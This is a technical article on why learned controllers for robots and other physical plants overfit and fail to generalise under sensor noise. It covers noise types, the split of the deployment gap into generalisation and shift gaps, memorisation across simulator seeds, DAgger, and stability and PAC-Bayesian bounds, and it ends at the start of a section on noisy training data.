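# Overfitting and Generalisation Failure under Sensor Noise in Learned Controllers

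## Learned controllers, noisy sensors and the gap between training and deployment

A learned controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for a physical machine, and is learned from recorded data or practice in a simulator instead of derived from an engineer's equations. Engineers call the rule a policy and the machine the plant, whether it is a drone, a robot arm or a chemical reactor. The plant, sensors, computers and actuators together make up a cyber-physical system. Learned policies have done well on some plants that are hard to control. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots trained in simulation, describes drone-racing policies that beat human champions. Most of the survey, however, is about policies that do well in training and then poorly on the machine, and noisy sensors are one reason this happens.

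### The feedback loop

At each time step $t$, the plant has a true state $x_t$, which for a drone might be its position, velocity and tilt. The sensors report an observation $y_t$ of that state. The policy computes a command $u_t$ from the observation, an actuator such as a motor or a valve carries out the command, and the plant moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$, where the cycle repeats. If a drone misreads its altitude, it moves to a different altitude and every later reading starts from there, whereas an image classifier that misreads a photograph gets only that one label wrong.

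Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to obtain a policy. A human or automatic expert runs the plant while a computer records each observation and the expert's command. Regression then fits a function that predicts the command from the observation, minimising the mismatch between predicted and recorded commands. A small mismatch does not guarantee that the plant will behave well, which is what the operator cares about.

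Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, a reward function scores each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Trial and error on hardware is slow and damages equipment, so much of this training happens in simulators, which can now run thousands of copies of a robot at once. The policy then adapts to the simulator's model of the sensors, including any errors in that model.

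Some designers use learning only for perception. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) took a plant with known linear dynamics and trained a map from camera images to part of the state, such as a vehicle's position. They fed the map's output to a conventional robust controller, which treats the map's error as sensor noise. They proved that this loop generalises, provided that the map and the images vary smoothly with the state and the training samples cover the state space densely enough.

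A controller can also be designed directly from recorded data, without an explicit model of the plant. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Optimization-Based Controllers for Regulation of Unknown Linear Systems* (2021) restates the lemma behind this approach. If the input varies enough during one long recorded run of a linear plant, every possible short trajectory of the plant is a weighted sum of windows cut from that recording. The technical condition, persistent excitation, is that a matrix built from overlapping windows of the input has full row rank. A designer can then search over the weights for a trajectory with a low value of the objective function. The lemma assumes that the recording is exact, but real recordings contain errors.

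### Kinds of sensor noise

Sensor noise, in the broad sense, is any difference between the observation and the quantity it is meant to report. The main kinds are these:

- White noise is a fresh random error in each reading, independent of the one before. In a fibre-optic gyroscope, which uses light to measure rotation, it comes from the photodetector and from shot noise in the light and the electronics, according to *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022).
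- A constant bias shifts every reading by the same amount, as when a gyroscope lying still on a bench reports a slow rotation. A step is a bias that begins suddenly. If a knock turns a car's radar in its mount, every bearing from then on is off by the same angle.
- An impulse is a large error that lasts for one or a few readings. Radar waves that bounce off reflective surroundings can produce a "ghost target", an obstacle that does not exist. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list these ghosts among the environmental faults of radar; one that vanishes after a scan or two reaches the controller as an impulse.
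- A periodic error repeats with a fixed period. An angle encoder that sits slightly off-centre on its shaft reads too high through one half of each turn and too low through the other.
- Drift is a bias that wanders. Gyroscope bias does so over anything from seconds to days, and temperature changes slowly pull car radars and LiDARs (laser range scanners) out of calibration.
- Dropout is a missing reading. Ageing timing circuits make a LiDAR drop whole frames, and highly absorptive surfaces return no echo. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, group missing data with the stuck sensor, which goes on repeating its last valid value and is harder to notice because the value looks plausible.
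- Delay is a correct reading that arrives late. A slow network has this effect, and the controller then acts on outdated information, which *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of faults in cyber-physical systems, counts among the causes of instability.

A single "noise level" figure doesn't distinguish white noise, constant bias and drift, which respond differently to averaging. Averaging $n$ readings from a stationary sensor divides the standard deviation of white noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred readings cut it to a tenth, but it leaves a constant bias unchanged. Drift also limits how much averaging helps. For the gyroscope plotted in *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017), white noise dominates for averaging times up to about 10 to 20 seconds, and slower errors dominate beyond that.

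Simulators tend to reproduce white noise and little else. Aljalbout and colleagues describe real sensor noise as often non-Gaussian, dependent on the state and correlated in time, whereas many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed variance. In underwater robotics, *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) compares nine hours of data from a real inertial sensor with the output of the sensor model in the simulator Stonefish. White noise dominated the simulated errors, which largely lacked the real device's slow bias drift.

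### Why a noisy sensor changes the kind of problem

If the sensors report the full state without error, the control problem is a Markov decision process, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and the command. A policy that uses only the latest reading can then be optimal.

When sensor readings are noisy, the latest reading is not enough to choose the best command. Suppose a drone's altimeter reads 2 metres but is often wrong by a metre. The drone could be at 1 metre or at 3, and the right command differs between them. Earlier readings help. If the last few, together with the commands issued in between, put the drone near 3 metres, the 2 is probably an error. The best policy therefore depends on the history of readings and commands, or on a summary of it called the belief, a probability distribution over states that the controller updates with every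 reading and command. A control problem of this kind is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Aljalbout and colleagues use as their general model of a robot.

How much past readings help a controller depends on the type of noise. Averaging many readings reduces white noise but does not remove a constant bias. The controller can detect a bias from past readings only when they conflict with what it has learned about the plant's motion. If the sensor delay is known and fixed, the controller needs only the latest reading and the commands issued since that reading was taken.

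Noise in the actuator is a different matter. Suppose the policy commands $u_t$ and the motor applies $\tilde u$ instead, with probability density $\rho(\tilde u \mid u_t)$. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting dynamics as

$$P'(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)=\int P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,\tilde u)\,\rho(\tilde u\mid u_t)\,d\tilde u .$$

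The integral averages over everything the motor might do, which gives an ordinary transition law. The plant is now more random, but its latest state is still enough to choose the command. This works because the motor's error depends only on the current command. If the motor weakens as it heats up, the error also depends on its temperature, which is hidden from the controller, and the problem is partially observable again. Bordne and Biedenkapp point out that action noise passes through the plant's dynamics before it affects the state, so the two kinds of noise should not be ranked by their standard deviations.

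### Overfitting and the two parts of the deployment gap

Training fits a policy to a finite sample of recorded runs or simulated episodes, each with its own starting point, gusts and sensor errors. A policy overfits when it adapts to features of that sample that will not recur. Its performance then keeps improving on the training sample but stays flat or worsens on new runs under identical conditions.

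The word has a looser use too. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained on simple Gaussian noise "may overfit" and fail under the more complicated noise of real sensors. Such a policy could have trained on unlimited episodes and would fail all the same, because the noise itself changed. To keep the two cases apart, take one trained policy $\hat\pi$, one cost function, and three quantities. $\hat C$ is the average cost measured over the $n$ training runs. $C_{\text{train}}$ is the expected cost over fresh runs under training conditions. $C_{\text{dep}}$ is the expected cost in deployment. Then

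$$\underbrace{C_{\text{dep}}-\hat C}_{\text{deployment gap}}=\underbrace{(C_{\text{train}}-\hat C)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}+\underbrace{(C_{\text{dep}}-C_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift gap}} .$$

The equation always holds because it only subtracts $C_{\text{train}}$ and adds it back. Suppose the measured training cost is 10, the cost on fresh episodes in the same simulator is 12, and the cost on the real machine is 19. The deployment gap is 9, of which 2 comes from the finite sample and 7 from the change of conditions. A designer with a simulator can easily estimate the cost on fresh episodes by running the finished policy on new episodes with training switched off.

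Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, made this division for reinforcement learning, calling the two parts intrinsic and external error. They state it as a bound on absolute sizes, which loses the signs. The signs matter because a negative shift gap can hide substantial overfitting. The shift gap is negative when deployment is easier than training, for instance because the simulator's noise was harsher than the real sensor's.

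Their analysis also shows why the average return measured in training overstates the policy's expected return. For a policy fixed in advance, whose returns lie within a range of width $c$, the average over $n$ runs falls within $c\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ of the true expectation with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, this margin is 14% of the range for 100 runs and 1.4% for 10,000. The bound does not apply to the trained policy, because training selected it for doing well on those same runs. If training chose among a million candidates, a bound that covers all of them at once widens to 30% of the range for 100 runs.

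The boundary between the two gaps depends on what counts as "training conditions". When a policy is trained on a limited number of game levels, Wang and colleagues classify its shortfall on test levels mostly as external error, even though the test levels come from the same distribution. If "training conditions" means the distribution, and the training levels are a sample from it, the shortfall belongs to the generalisation gap. This definition is more useful for controllers because training on more levels would close the gap.

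When all training takes place in a simulator, roboticists call the shift gap the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a metric's value in simulation minus its value in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute size of this difference the performance gap and distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the two environments themselves. A simulator may model a sensor badly and still produce a policy that works, if the policy does not depend on the detail that is wrong. A policy can also fail despite a good sensor model, and a test on clean input gives little warning of this. Windmann and colleagues fed corrupted sensor histories to forecasting models, which predict a plant's readings but do not control it, and found that the models' ranking on clean input could differ from their ranking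 under the worst fault.

### The cost that no training removes

Even the best possible controller performs worse with noisy sensors than with perfect ones. Let $C^*_{\text{clean}}$ be the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve with perfect sensors, and $C^*_{\text{noisy}}$ the lowest achievable with the actual sensors, given the whole history of readings and unlimited computation. The unavoidable noise cost is $C^*_{\text{noisy}}-C^*_{\text{clean}}$.

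Sensor noise raises the cost of even the optimal policy. If training used the same noise as deployment, both $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{dep}}$ include this increase, and it cancels out of the shift gap. If training used clean sensors, the increase appears in the shift gap and looks like a failure of training. Suppose the policy in the example was trained with clean sensors, and the optimal cost is 11 with clean sensors and 16 with noisy ones. The shift gap is 7, but the trained policy costs 19 on the real machine and the best possible policy would still cost 16, so retraining can reduce the cost by at most 3. Any further reduction requires a better sensor.

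For most plants nobody can compute $C^*_{\text{noisy}}$ exactly. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, bound it instead. They work with rewards between 0 and 1, and for a single decision the bound needs two numbers: the best expected reward $R^{\perp}$ of a policy that ignores the sensor, and the mutual information $I$ between reading and state. In its most familiar form, the best achievable reward $R^*$ must satisfy

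$$R^*\ln\frac{R^*}{R^{\perp}}+(1-R^*)\ln\frac{1-R^*}{1-R^{\perp}}\le I .$$

A robot that must dodge left or right, with each side correct half the time, has $R^{\perp}=0.5$. If its sensor carries 0.1 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the inequality gives $R^*\le 0.72$. This bound is tight, because a sensor that indicates the correct side 72% of the time carries about this much information, and a policy that follows it succeeds 72% of the time. A larger network or longer training would not raise this limit. Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to many steps by dynamic programming. For a harder task, obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor, they use the bound as an upper limit on the optimum and the performance of specific policies as a lower limit.

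### Costs, returns and an example plant

Many experiments report return, where higher is better, so a policy that does worse in deployment has a lower return there than in training. The reward is sometimes a nonlinear function of cost rather than simply its negative. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compute a quadratic cost $J$ at each step from the distance to the goal and the size of the command, and turn it into a reward of $e^{-J}$. A step with zero cost earns 1, a cost of 1 earns 0.37, and a cost of 5 earns 0.007. Once the machine is far off course, further error hardly lowers the return, so two policies with returns near zero may differ greatly in how badly they fail. Glossop and colleagues also divide each episode's return by its length, which is at most 250 steps,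 so a run that ends early is averaged only over the steps it lasted.

A plant whose state is a single number is enough to study most of these effects by hand:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=x_t+v_t .$$

Here $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and $v_t$ is the sensor noise. Without control the plant diverges, because each step multiplies any deviation from zero by 1.2. The controller has to keep pushing the state back towards zero using only $y_t$.

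## Overfitting from too little data and too little variety

If the example plant has no disturbance or sensor noise and every training episode starts at $x_0=1$, the feedback rule $u_t=-1.2\,y_t$ brings the state to zero in one step. A fixed list of commands, $-1.2$ at the first step and zero afterwards, does the same without using the sensor. Both have the same training cost, so further training on these episodes cannot distinguish them. From $x_0=2$, the feedback rule still brings the state to zero in one step, but the fixed list leaves it at 1.2 after the first step. The plant then multiplies the state by 1.2 at every step, so it reaches 6.2 by step 10 and keeps growing.

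### How a policy memorises

A policy that receives only the latest reading can still reproduce a memorised sequence of commands, even though it can't count steps. When every episode follows the same path, each reading tends to occur at one point on the path, so it indicates how far the episode has progressed. A large network can learn the right command for every reading on that path and still produce arbitrary commands for all other readings.

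Simulated gusts and sensor errors are not enough to prevent overfitting. A simulator is deterministic, and all its random numbers follow from a starting value called the seed. If training reuses one seed, the same gust arrives at the same step of every episode, and the policy can learn to correct for it in advance. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) argue in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that memorisation is then effectively inevitable, because with enough training the policy sees all the variation there is.

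Behaviour cloning can memorise its demonstrations in much the same way. One popular cloning method, the diffusion policy, starts from random numbers and uses camera images to refine them step by step into a short sequence of robot motions. These networks typically have over 100 million parameters and train on 50 to 200 demonstrations. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, with the cup positions spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. They then placed the cup between the training positions, moved it slowly through the empty square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, and put pictures of a cat and a dog in front of the robot. They compared each resulting motion with the training motions and found that in every condition the policy almost exactly replayed one of the 30.

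He and colleagues consider this an advantage when demonstrations are scarce, since the policy looks at fresh images after each short motion and can then switch to another. They also built a simple lookup table that finds the nearest training image and returns its motion. On relatively small datasets, it matched the diffusion policy while using 0.34% of the computing time. However, their score measures recall, and a perfectly recalled motion can still miss the cup. The lookup table does raise a warning when the nearest training image is too far away, whereas the diffusion policy gave no warning for the cat.

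### Separating training seeds from test seeds

Zhang and colleagues split their training and test data by seed because the seed is a simulator's only source of variation. They trained policies on 1 to 100 seeds and estimated the generalisation gap directly by subtracting the average return on 100 unseen test seeds from the average return on the training seeds.

The number of seeds a policy needed depended on the task. In Acrobot, the policy must swing the tip of a two-link pendulum above its base using only a motor at the joint between the links. Policies overfitted with few seeds but generalised with about 10 or more, whether they received six numbers describing the joints or images of the screen. On Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, policies showed a clear generalisation gap with images but none with the four state variables. Policies for an arm reaching for a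 random target also generalised well.

Thrower, in which an arm throws a ball into a box placed at random, needed five seeds. Its returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The average test return rose from about −101 with one training seed to −53 with five, but only to −50 with 100. Zhang and colleagues then made the task harder by using five boxes and adding an input that identifies the correct one. This version still had a gap between training and test returns at 100 seeds. With a single seed, its test return rose slightly early in training, then fell while the training return kept improving.

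Ten seeds is therefore not a general rule. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their simulated tasks needed so few because they contain little noise and few accidental patterns. In another of their tasks, where the policy uncovers a photograph or handwritten digit piece by piece and identifies what it shows, a generalisation gap remained even with 10,000 training images.

Zhang and colleagues corrupted the reward to test how much arbitrary detail a policy could memorise, which the gap between training and test performance does not measure. They divided the range of one state variable into three bins and, with probability $p$, gave each bin a random reward multiplier between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each seed but differed between seeds, so nothing learned about them would carry over to new seeds. They trained the policies on the corrupted reward and scored them on the true one.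 With one training seed, the policies learned the random reward. With 100 seeds, there were too many multipliers to memorise, and the Cartpole policies followed the true reward until performance collapsed at $p=1$, where every bin had a random multiplier. Cartpole is a lenient test, because any policy that keeps the episode going scores well on the true reward.

In further tests, they changed the conditions after training. Multiplying Thrower's initial state by up to 20 barely affected a policy that had trained on 100 seeds, with a return of −50.3 against −49.7. Noise in the observations did far more damage. Zhang and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to each observation at test time only, and obtained these average returns on Thrower:

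| Noise variance | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 10 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −99.1 | −74.4 | −52.3 | −52.7 | −49.8 |
| 0.1 | −106.0 | −84.8 | −69.0 | −72.6 | −64.2 |
| 0.2 | −114.8 | −100.0 | −106.3 | −103.0 | −93.7 |

The 100-seed policy is the best in every row of the table, which Zhang and colleagues read as one more case in which more seeds help. But its lead over the one-seed policy shrinks from 49 points without noise to 21 at the highest noise level. The five-seed policy, which generalised well on clean readings, loses 54 points and ends up below the two-seed policy. On the image version of Acrobot, every policy falls to a return of about −200 once the noise variance reaches 0.002, regardless of the number of seeds, including one that scored −84 without noise. More seeds closed the generalisation gap but left a large shift gap. Some of that loss may be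 unavoidable noise cost, but we cannot tell how much because no policy in these experiments was trained with noise.

These are small experiments by current standards. Simulators can now draw a new seed for every episode, so a shortage of seeds is easy to fix. Variety is still hard to get when each example needs a person, a real machine or a slow expert controller.

### More records without more coverage

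Model predictive control (MPC) is a slow expert because at every step it solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of time, carries out the first command and starts again. In *Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks*, Vijayasri Mohan Kumar (2022) trained a network to imitate an MPC and run in real time. The plant was a simulated bicycle robot with four state variables (position, velocity, orientation and steering) and two commands (acceleration and angular velocity). Position and velocity were bounded at ±2, and orientation and steering at ±1.

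The datasets held 400,000, 800,000 and 1.4 million points, from 1,600, 3,200 and 5,600 simulated runs. With 400,000 points, the network tracked the MPC almost perfectly on runs that started inside the bounds but poorly on runs that started outside. Doubling the data made the match inside the bounds even closer, but runs that started outside now diverged. Vijayasri Mohan Kumar then perturbed the recorded states with Gaussian noise, hoping to widen the region they covered. The network trained on the perturbed 800,000 points no longer settled at the equilibrium but kept oscillating around it, and training on the perturbed 1.4 million points did not stop the oscillation.

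The preprint does not give the size of the noise or say whether the MPC recomputed its commands for the perturbed states. If the MPC did not, the data paired each perturbed state with the command for the original state, which biases the fitted rule. The failure is therefore weak evidence against deliberately training with noise, which other researchers have done more carefully.

Doubling the number of runs helped so little outside the bounds because a good controller produces repetitive records. Suppose the expert for the example plant uses $u_t=-0.7\,y_t$, with no disturbance and a perfect sensor. Each step then halves the state, since $1.2-0.7=0.5$, and after seven steps less than 1% of the initial deviation is left. A run of 250 steps, the length that the bicycle figures imply, would contain about seven informative records and more than 240 nearly identical ones in which the state and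 the control input are both close to zero. A thousand such runs from the same range of starting points would still contain no records from outside that range.

Collecting points in different places worked much better. In dataset aggregation (DAgger), the network drives the robot, the MPC supplies the command it would have given in each state the network reaches, and the network is retrained on the enlarged dataset. Vijayasri Mohan Kumar began with 50,000 points and added 10,000 in each of ten rounds. The final 150,000 points were about a ninth as many as in the largest cloning dataset. The error between the network's commands and the MPC's rose from 0.32 to 0.43 after two rounds, as the network strayed into unfamiliar states, then fell to 0.23 after ten. By then the network also handled starts outside the bounds. The evidence comes from a few plotted runs in a single-author preprint, and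 the training was not repeated, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a ninefold difference in data.

Much larger robot policies also do worse in states that their demonstrations rarely visit. *RoboRecover* (2026) compares how well policies perform a task from its usual initial state and from an off-course state, reached by replaying the first part of an earlier run. The instruction and the criterion for success stay the same, but every policy did worse from the off-course states. The success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 96.83% to 54.00%.

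*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured the effect of variety in training data, using over 40,000 human demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one task, a robot pours water from a bottle it has never handled. With 8 bottles in the training data, a policy trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did much worse than one trained on all of them, but with 32 bottles it did almost as well. Adding environments also improved performance when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. According to the summary of these results in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations for 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, or about 50 per pair. A policy trained on 32 pairs succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments.

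More variety can also worsen some kinds of generalisation when the model and the dataset stay small. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compared navigation policies trained in one scene with policies trained in four. The extra scenes improved performance in unseen scenes but worsened it on new pairs of start and goal, most of all for behaviour cloning. This is probably because similar pairs require different routes in different scenes, so the training examples conflict.

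Imitation loss can also be a misleading measure of overfitting in a cloned policy. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025) measures the generalisation gap in this loss rather than in the plant's cost, which can only be measured by running the policy. But *Data Scaling Laws* found that the error in predicted commands on held-out demonstrations often did not correlate with performance on the robot. He et al. describe it as common practice to train diffusion policies until their held-out loss is high, because they then work better on the robot.

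### A guarantee from stability

Test runs measure the generalisation gap, but learning theory can also bound it in advance. One way is to work out how much the trained controller depends on any single training example. If replacing one example would hardly change the controller, it cannot have memorised much about that example.

Suppose there are $N$ independent training samples and every loss lies between 0 and $M$. A training method has uniform stability $\eta$ if replacing any one sample, in any dataset, changes the loss on any test sample by at most $\eta$. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, quotes the following bound from earlier work by Kutin and Niyogi. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data,

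$$C_{\text{train}}-\hat C\;\le\;\eta+(N\eta+M)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\hat C$ is the average loss on the training samples and $C_{\text{train}}$ the expected loss on a fresh sample from the same distribution.

With $\eta=1/N$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.245 and the bracket is 2 for $N=100$, so the gap is at most $0.01+0.49=0.50$, half the range of the loss. The bound falls to 0.16 for $N=1{,}000$ and 0.05 for $N=10{,}000$. This improvement depends on $\eta$ shrinking as $N$ grows. If $\eta$ stayed at 0.01, the bracket would be 101 at $N=10{,}000$ and the bound would be about 2.5, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

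The samples must also be independent, and successive points from one run are not. The largest bicycle dataset has 1.4 million points but only 5,600 runs. With the same $M$ and $\delta$, and $\eta$ again equal to $1/N$, counting runs gives a bound of 0.066, whereas counting points would give 0.004.

Fabiani's own contribution is to find out where $\eta$ comes from when the learned rule sits in a feedback loop. He imagines two controllers whose training sets differ in one sample and starts both from the same state. From then on their commands differ for two reasons. The two rules are slightly different, so they would disagree even on identical readings. And once the states have drifted apart, the controllers no longer receive identical readings. He treats the disagreement between the rules as a disturbance, and the rest as the loop's response to it. The result is a product of three factors:

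$$\eta\;\le\;\kappa\,\zeta_N\,G .$$

Here $\zeta_N$ is the most that replacing one sample can change the learned rule's command at any reading, $G$ is the factor by which the loop amplifies this change as it passes into the state, and $\kappa$ is how steeply the loss varies with the state. The loss depends only on the state at the end of a run, so the guarantee does not cover loss accumulated during the run.

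The example plant gives a feel for $G$. Let both rules respond to the reading with a gain of 0.7, and let their commands differ by at most $\zeta$ at any reading. Without sensor noise, the difference $\Delta$ between the two states obeys

$$|\Delta_{t+1}|\le 0.5\,|\Delta_t|+\zeta ,$$

so it never exceeds $\zeta/(1-0.5)=2\zeta$. With a gain of 0.3 the factor 0.5 becomes 0.9 and the limit rises to $10\zeta$. With a gain of 0.1 it becomes 1.1, and the difference can grow without limit. The dataset and the difference between the rules are the same in all three cases. For plants with many state variables, Fabiani replaces this sum by a matrix inequality that a standard optimisation program can solve, which certifies a value of $G$ if one exists.

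He proves that $\zeta_N$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for several kinds of learning, including sample averages, regularised fits with a strongly convex objective, and kernel ridge regression, which predicts a command from a weighted combination of nearby training examples. Deep networks have non-convex training objectives, so the proof for regularised fits does not cover them.

Fabiani's controller example uses kernel ridge regression on a plant with two state variables. A linear controller already stabilises the plant, and an expert adds a nonlinear correction of at most 0.6, which the regression learns from between $N = 25$ and $N = 1{,}000$ samples spread evenly over a square. For each dataset size, he tried 30 replacements of a single sample and recorded the largest change in the learned correction and the largest difference in the state after 40 steps. Both fell roughly in proportion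 to $1/N$, so more data also made the closed loop less sensitive to replacing one sample.

The theory predicts the rate well but gives only a loose limit on the size of the change. If the regularisation constant of 0.001 in the simulation is the one in the theorem, the theorem guarantees only that replacing one of 1,000 samples changes the command by less than about 39, although the whole correction never exceeds 0.6. The example also has exact samples and no sensor noise, and its data cover the region evenly, which recorded runs seldom do.

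### PAC-Bayesian control

A training method can also limit overfitting by penalising the controller for departing from the designer's beliefs before seeing any data. PAC-Bayesian ("probably approximately correct" Bayesian) theory includes this penalty in a bound on the expected loss on new data. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to controllers trained on a finite set of recorded disturbance sequences.

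The designer first chooses a prior, a probability distribution over controller parameters $\theta$ that must not depend on the training data. Training produces another distribution, the posterior, and the designer draws one controller from it to run the plant. The posterior depends on the cost of each controller. It is not derived from the prior by Bayes' rule, because the disturbances have the same probability whatever the controller is and so carry no information about $\theta$ in the usual Bayesian sense.

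Both distributions contain only stabilising controllers. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues assume that the plant's dynamics are known and that the plant is stable, either on its own or under a simpler controller. At each step, their controller subtracts the state the model predicted from the observed state to recover the disturbance, which it feeds into a neural network that is stable for every setting of its weights. Such a controller cannot destabilise the plant however badly it overfits, although it can still perform poorly or hit an obstacle. The stability proof covers only disturbances of finite total energy, which excludes persistent Gaussian noise.

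Let $p(\theta)$ and $q(\theta)$ be the prior and posterior densities, $N$ the number of recorded sequences, and $M$ an upper limit on the cost of a run. (They squash unbounded costs below $M$ with a hyperbolic tangent.) For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data and the draw of $\theta$,

$$C_{\text{train}}(\theta)\;\le\;\hat C(\theta)+\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}+\frac1\lambda\ln\frac1\delta+\frac{\lambda M^2}{8N}.$$

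The term with $q/p$ is the charge for learning. It is large when the data have made a controller far more probable than the prior did. The posterior that minimises the expected bound is

$$q(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda\hat C(\theta)},$$

so $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training cost outweighs the prior. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues recommend $\lambda=\sqrt{8N\ln(1/\delta)}/M$.

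For 32 sequences, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this gives $\lambda\approx24$. A controller with a training cost of 0.10 is about 11 times as probable as one with a cost of 0.20, if the two were equally probable under the prior. The last two terms of the bound total 0.19, about the margin needed for a controller chosen without any data. If training has raised the density at $\theta$ a thousandfold, the term that accounts for learning adds another 0.28.

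Their introductory experiment uses the plant $x_t=0.8\,x_{t-1}+0.1\,u_{t-1}+w_t$, where $w_t$ has an average of 0.3, unknown to the designer. The controller has two parameters, a gain and a constant offset that should cancel this average. With only eight recorded sequences, the controller that minimised the training cost was far from the ideal one, while the posterior had most of its mass near the ideal. With 512 sequences, both were near the ideal. A prior centred on the correct offset gave a tighter bound than one that only restricted the average to between −0.5 and 0.5.

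In the main experiment by Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues, two simulated robots must pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or the walls. Only their initial state is random. The researchers trained networks of about 900 parameters on 32 initial states and tested them on 500 new ones. For one network, trained only to minimise the training cost, the average cost was about 5% higher in testing (0.0904) than in training (0.0857). Its collision rate rose from zero to 4.6%, so a small gap in average cost can accompany the failures that matter most to an operator.

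The PAC-Bayesian controllers collided in 0.65% to 0.91% of the test runs. The best of them approximated the posterior with five candidate controllers and had a test cost of 0.073, but took about five times as long to train. Its test cost was well below its training cost of 0.087 to 0.089. The paper doesn't explain this gap, and less overfitting can't account for it, because that could only bring the test cost down towards the training cost. The results for the version with one candidate are easier to interpret. Its cost barely changed between training and testing (0.0871 and 0.0881 with one type of network), and it took only slightly longer to train than the plain method.

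With one candidate and a Gaussian prior, the method amounts to minimising the training cost plus a penalty on the squared parameters, which is known as weight decay. The plain method had no such penalty, so the fall in collisions shows that regularisation helps, but not that a PAC-Bayesian derivation is needed.

The derivation adds a bound on the cost, but for the two robots its direct version exceeded 1, the largest possible cost, for all datasets of up to 128 sequences. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues fixed this by learning a prior from one part of the data and applying the bound to the other, which keeps the prior independent of the data that the bound uses. All the resulting bounds were below 1, even with four sequences, and every test cost was below its bound. With 32 sequences, however, the bound's constant terms alone are at least 0.19, about twice the controllers' actual cost.

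### When deployment does not match the training data

Both guarantees limit $C_{\text{train}}-\hat C$ but not $C_{\text{dep}}-C_{\text{train}}$, because they require deployment to draw from the same distribution as the training samples. In the earlier example of a deployment gap of 9, they would apply to the 2 that came from the finite sample but not to the 7 that came from changed conditions. Collecting more data under the old conditions would tighten the bound but would not reduce the 7.

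A cloned controller's readings can shift away from its training data even when its surroundings stay the same. The training readings come from runs that the expert controlled, but in deployment the controller's own commands determine which readings come next. Fabiani warns that these readings may differ from the training distribution, and that the controller's errors pass through the dynamics repeatedly. The learned rule has to be accurate in every state the system reaches, which a small average error on the recorded samples does not guarantee.

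Sensor noise enters PAC-Bayesian control through the subtraction that recovers the disturbance. The method assumes that the controller observes the exact state. Suppose it instead receives $y_t=x_t+v_t$ on the introductory plant. Subtracting the model's prediction then gives

$$y_t-0.8\,y_{t-1}-0.1\,u_{t-1}=w_t+v_t-0.8\,v_{t-1}.$$

The controller responds to sensor errors as if they were a disturbance. If the sensor noise is white, this false disturbance has a standard deviation 1.28 times that of the noise. A bound computed from runs with exact states does not include the resulting cost.

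The bound can also cover sensor noise. It would hold for a controller trained on noisy readings if each training sample included a sequence of sensor errors as well as disturbances, and if both came from the same distribution in deployment as in training. It would not cover a sensor whose noise changed after training.

One can extend such a bound to a changed distribution, but the extension quickly becomes useless. If the cost lies between 0 and $M$, then

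$$C_{\text{dep}}-C_{\text{train}}\le M\,d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Suppose training used white Gaussian noise and the real sensor has the same noise plus a constant bias of a fifth of its standard deviation. For a single reading $d$ is only 0.08. Over a run of 100 readings it is 0.68, because a hundred readings together reveal the bias fairly reliably, and the inequality then allows the expected cost to rise by 68% of its range. The actual rise may be far smaller, since it depends on how strongly the policy and the plant respond to the bias, which the distance ignores.

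## Noise in the training data

Sensor errors in training data harm learned policies and plant models in two ways. A flexible model trained on few records overfits to their errors, which more data fixes. Noise in a regression's input also makes the fitted effect of that input too small, and this bias remains however much data is added.

### Errors that average out

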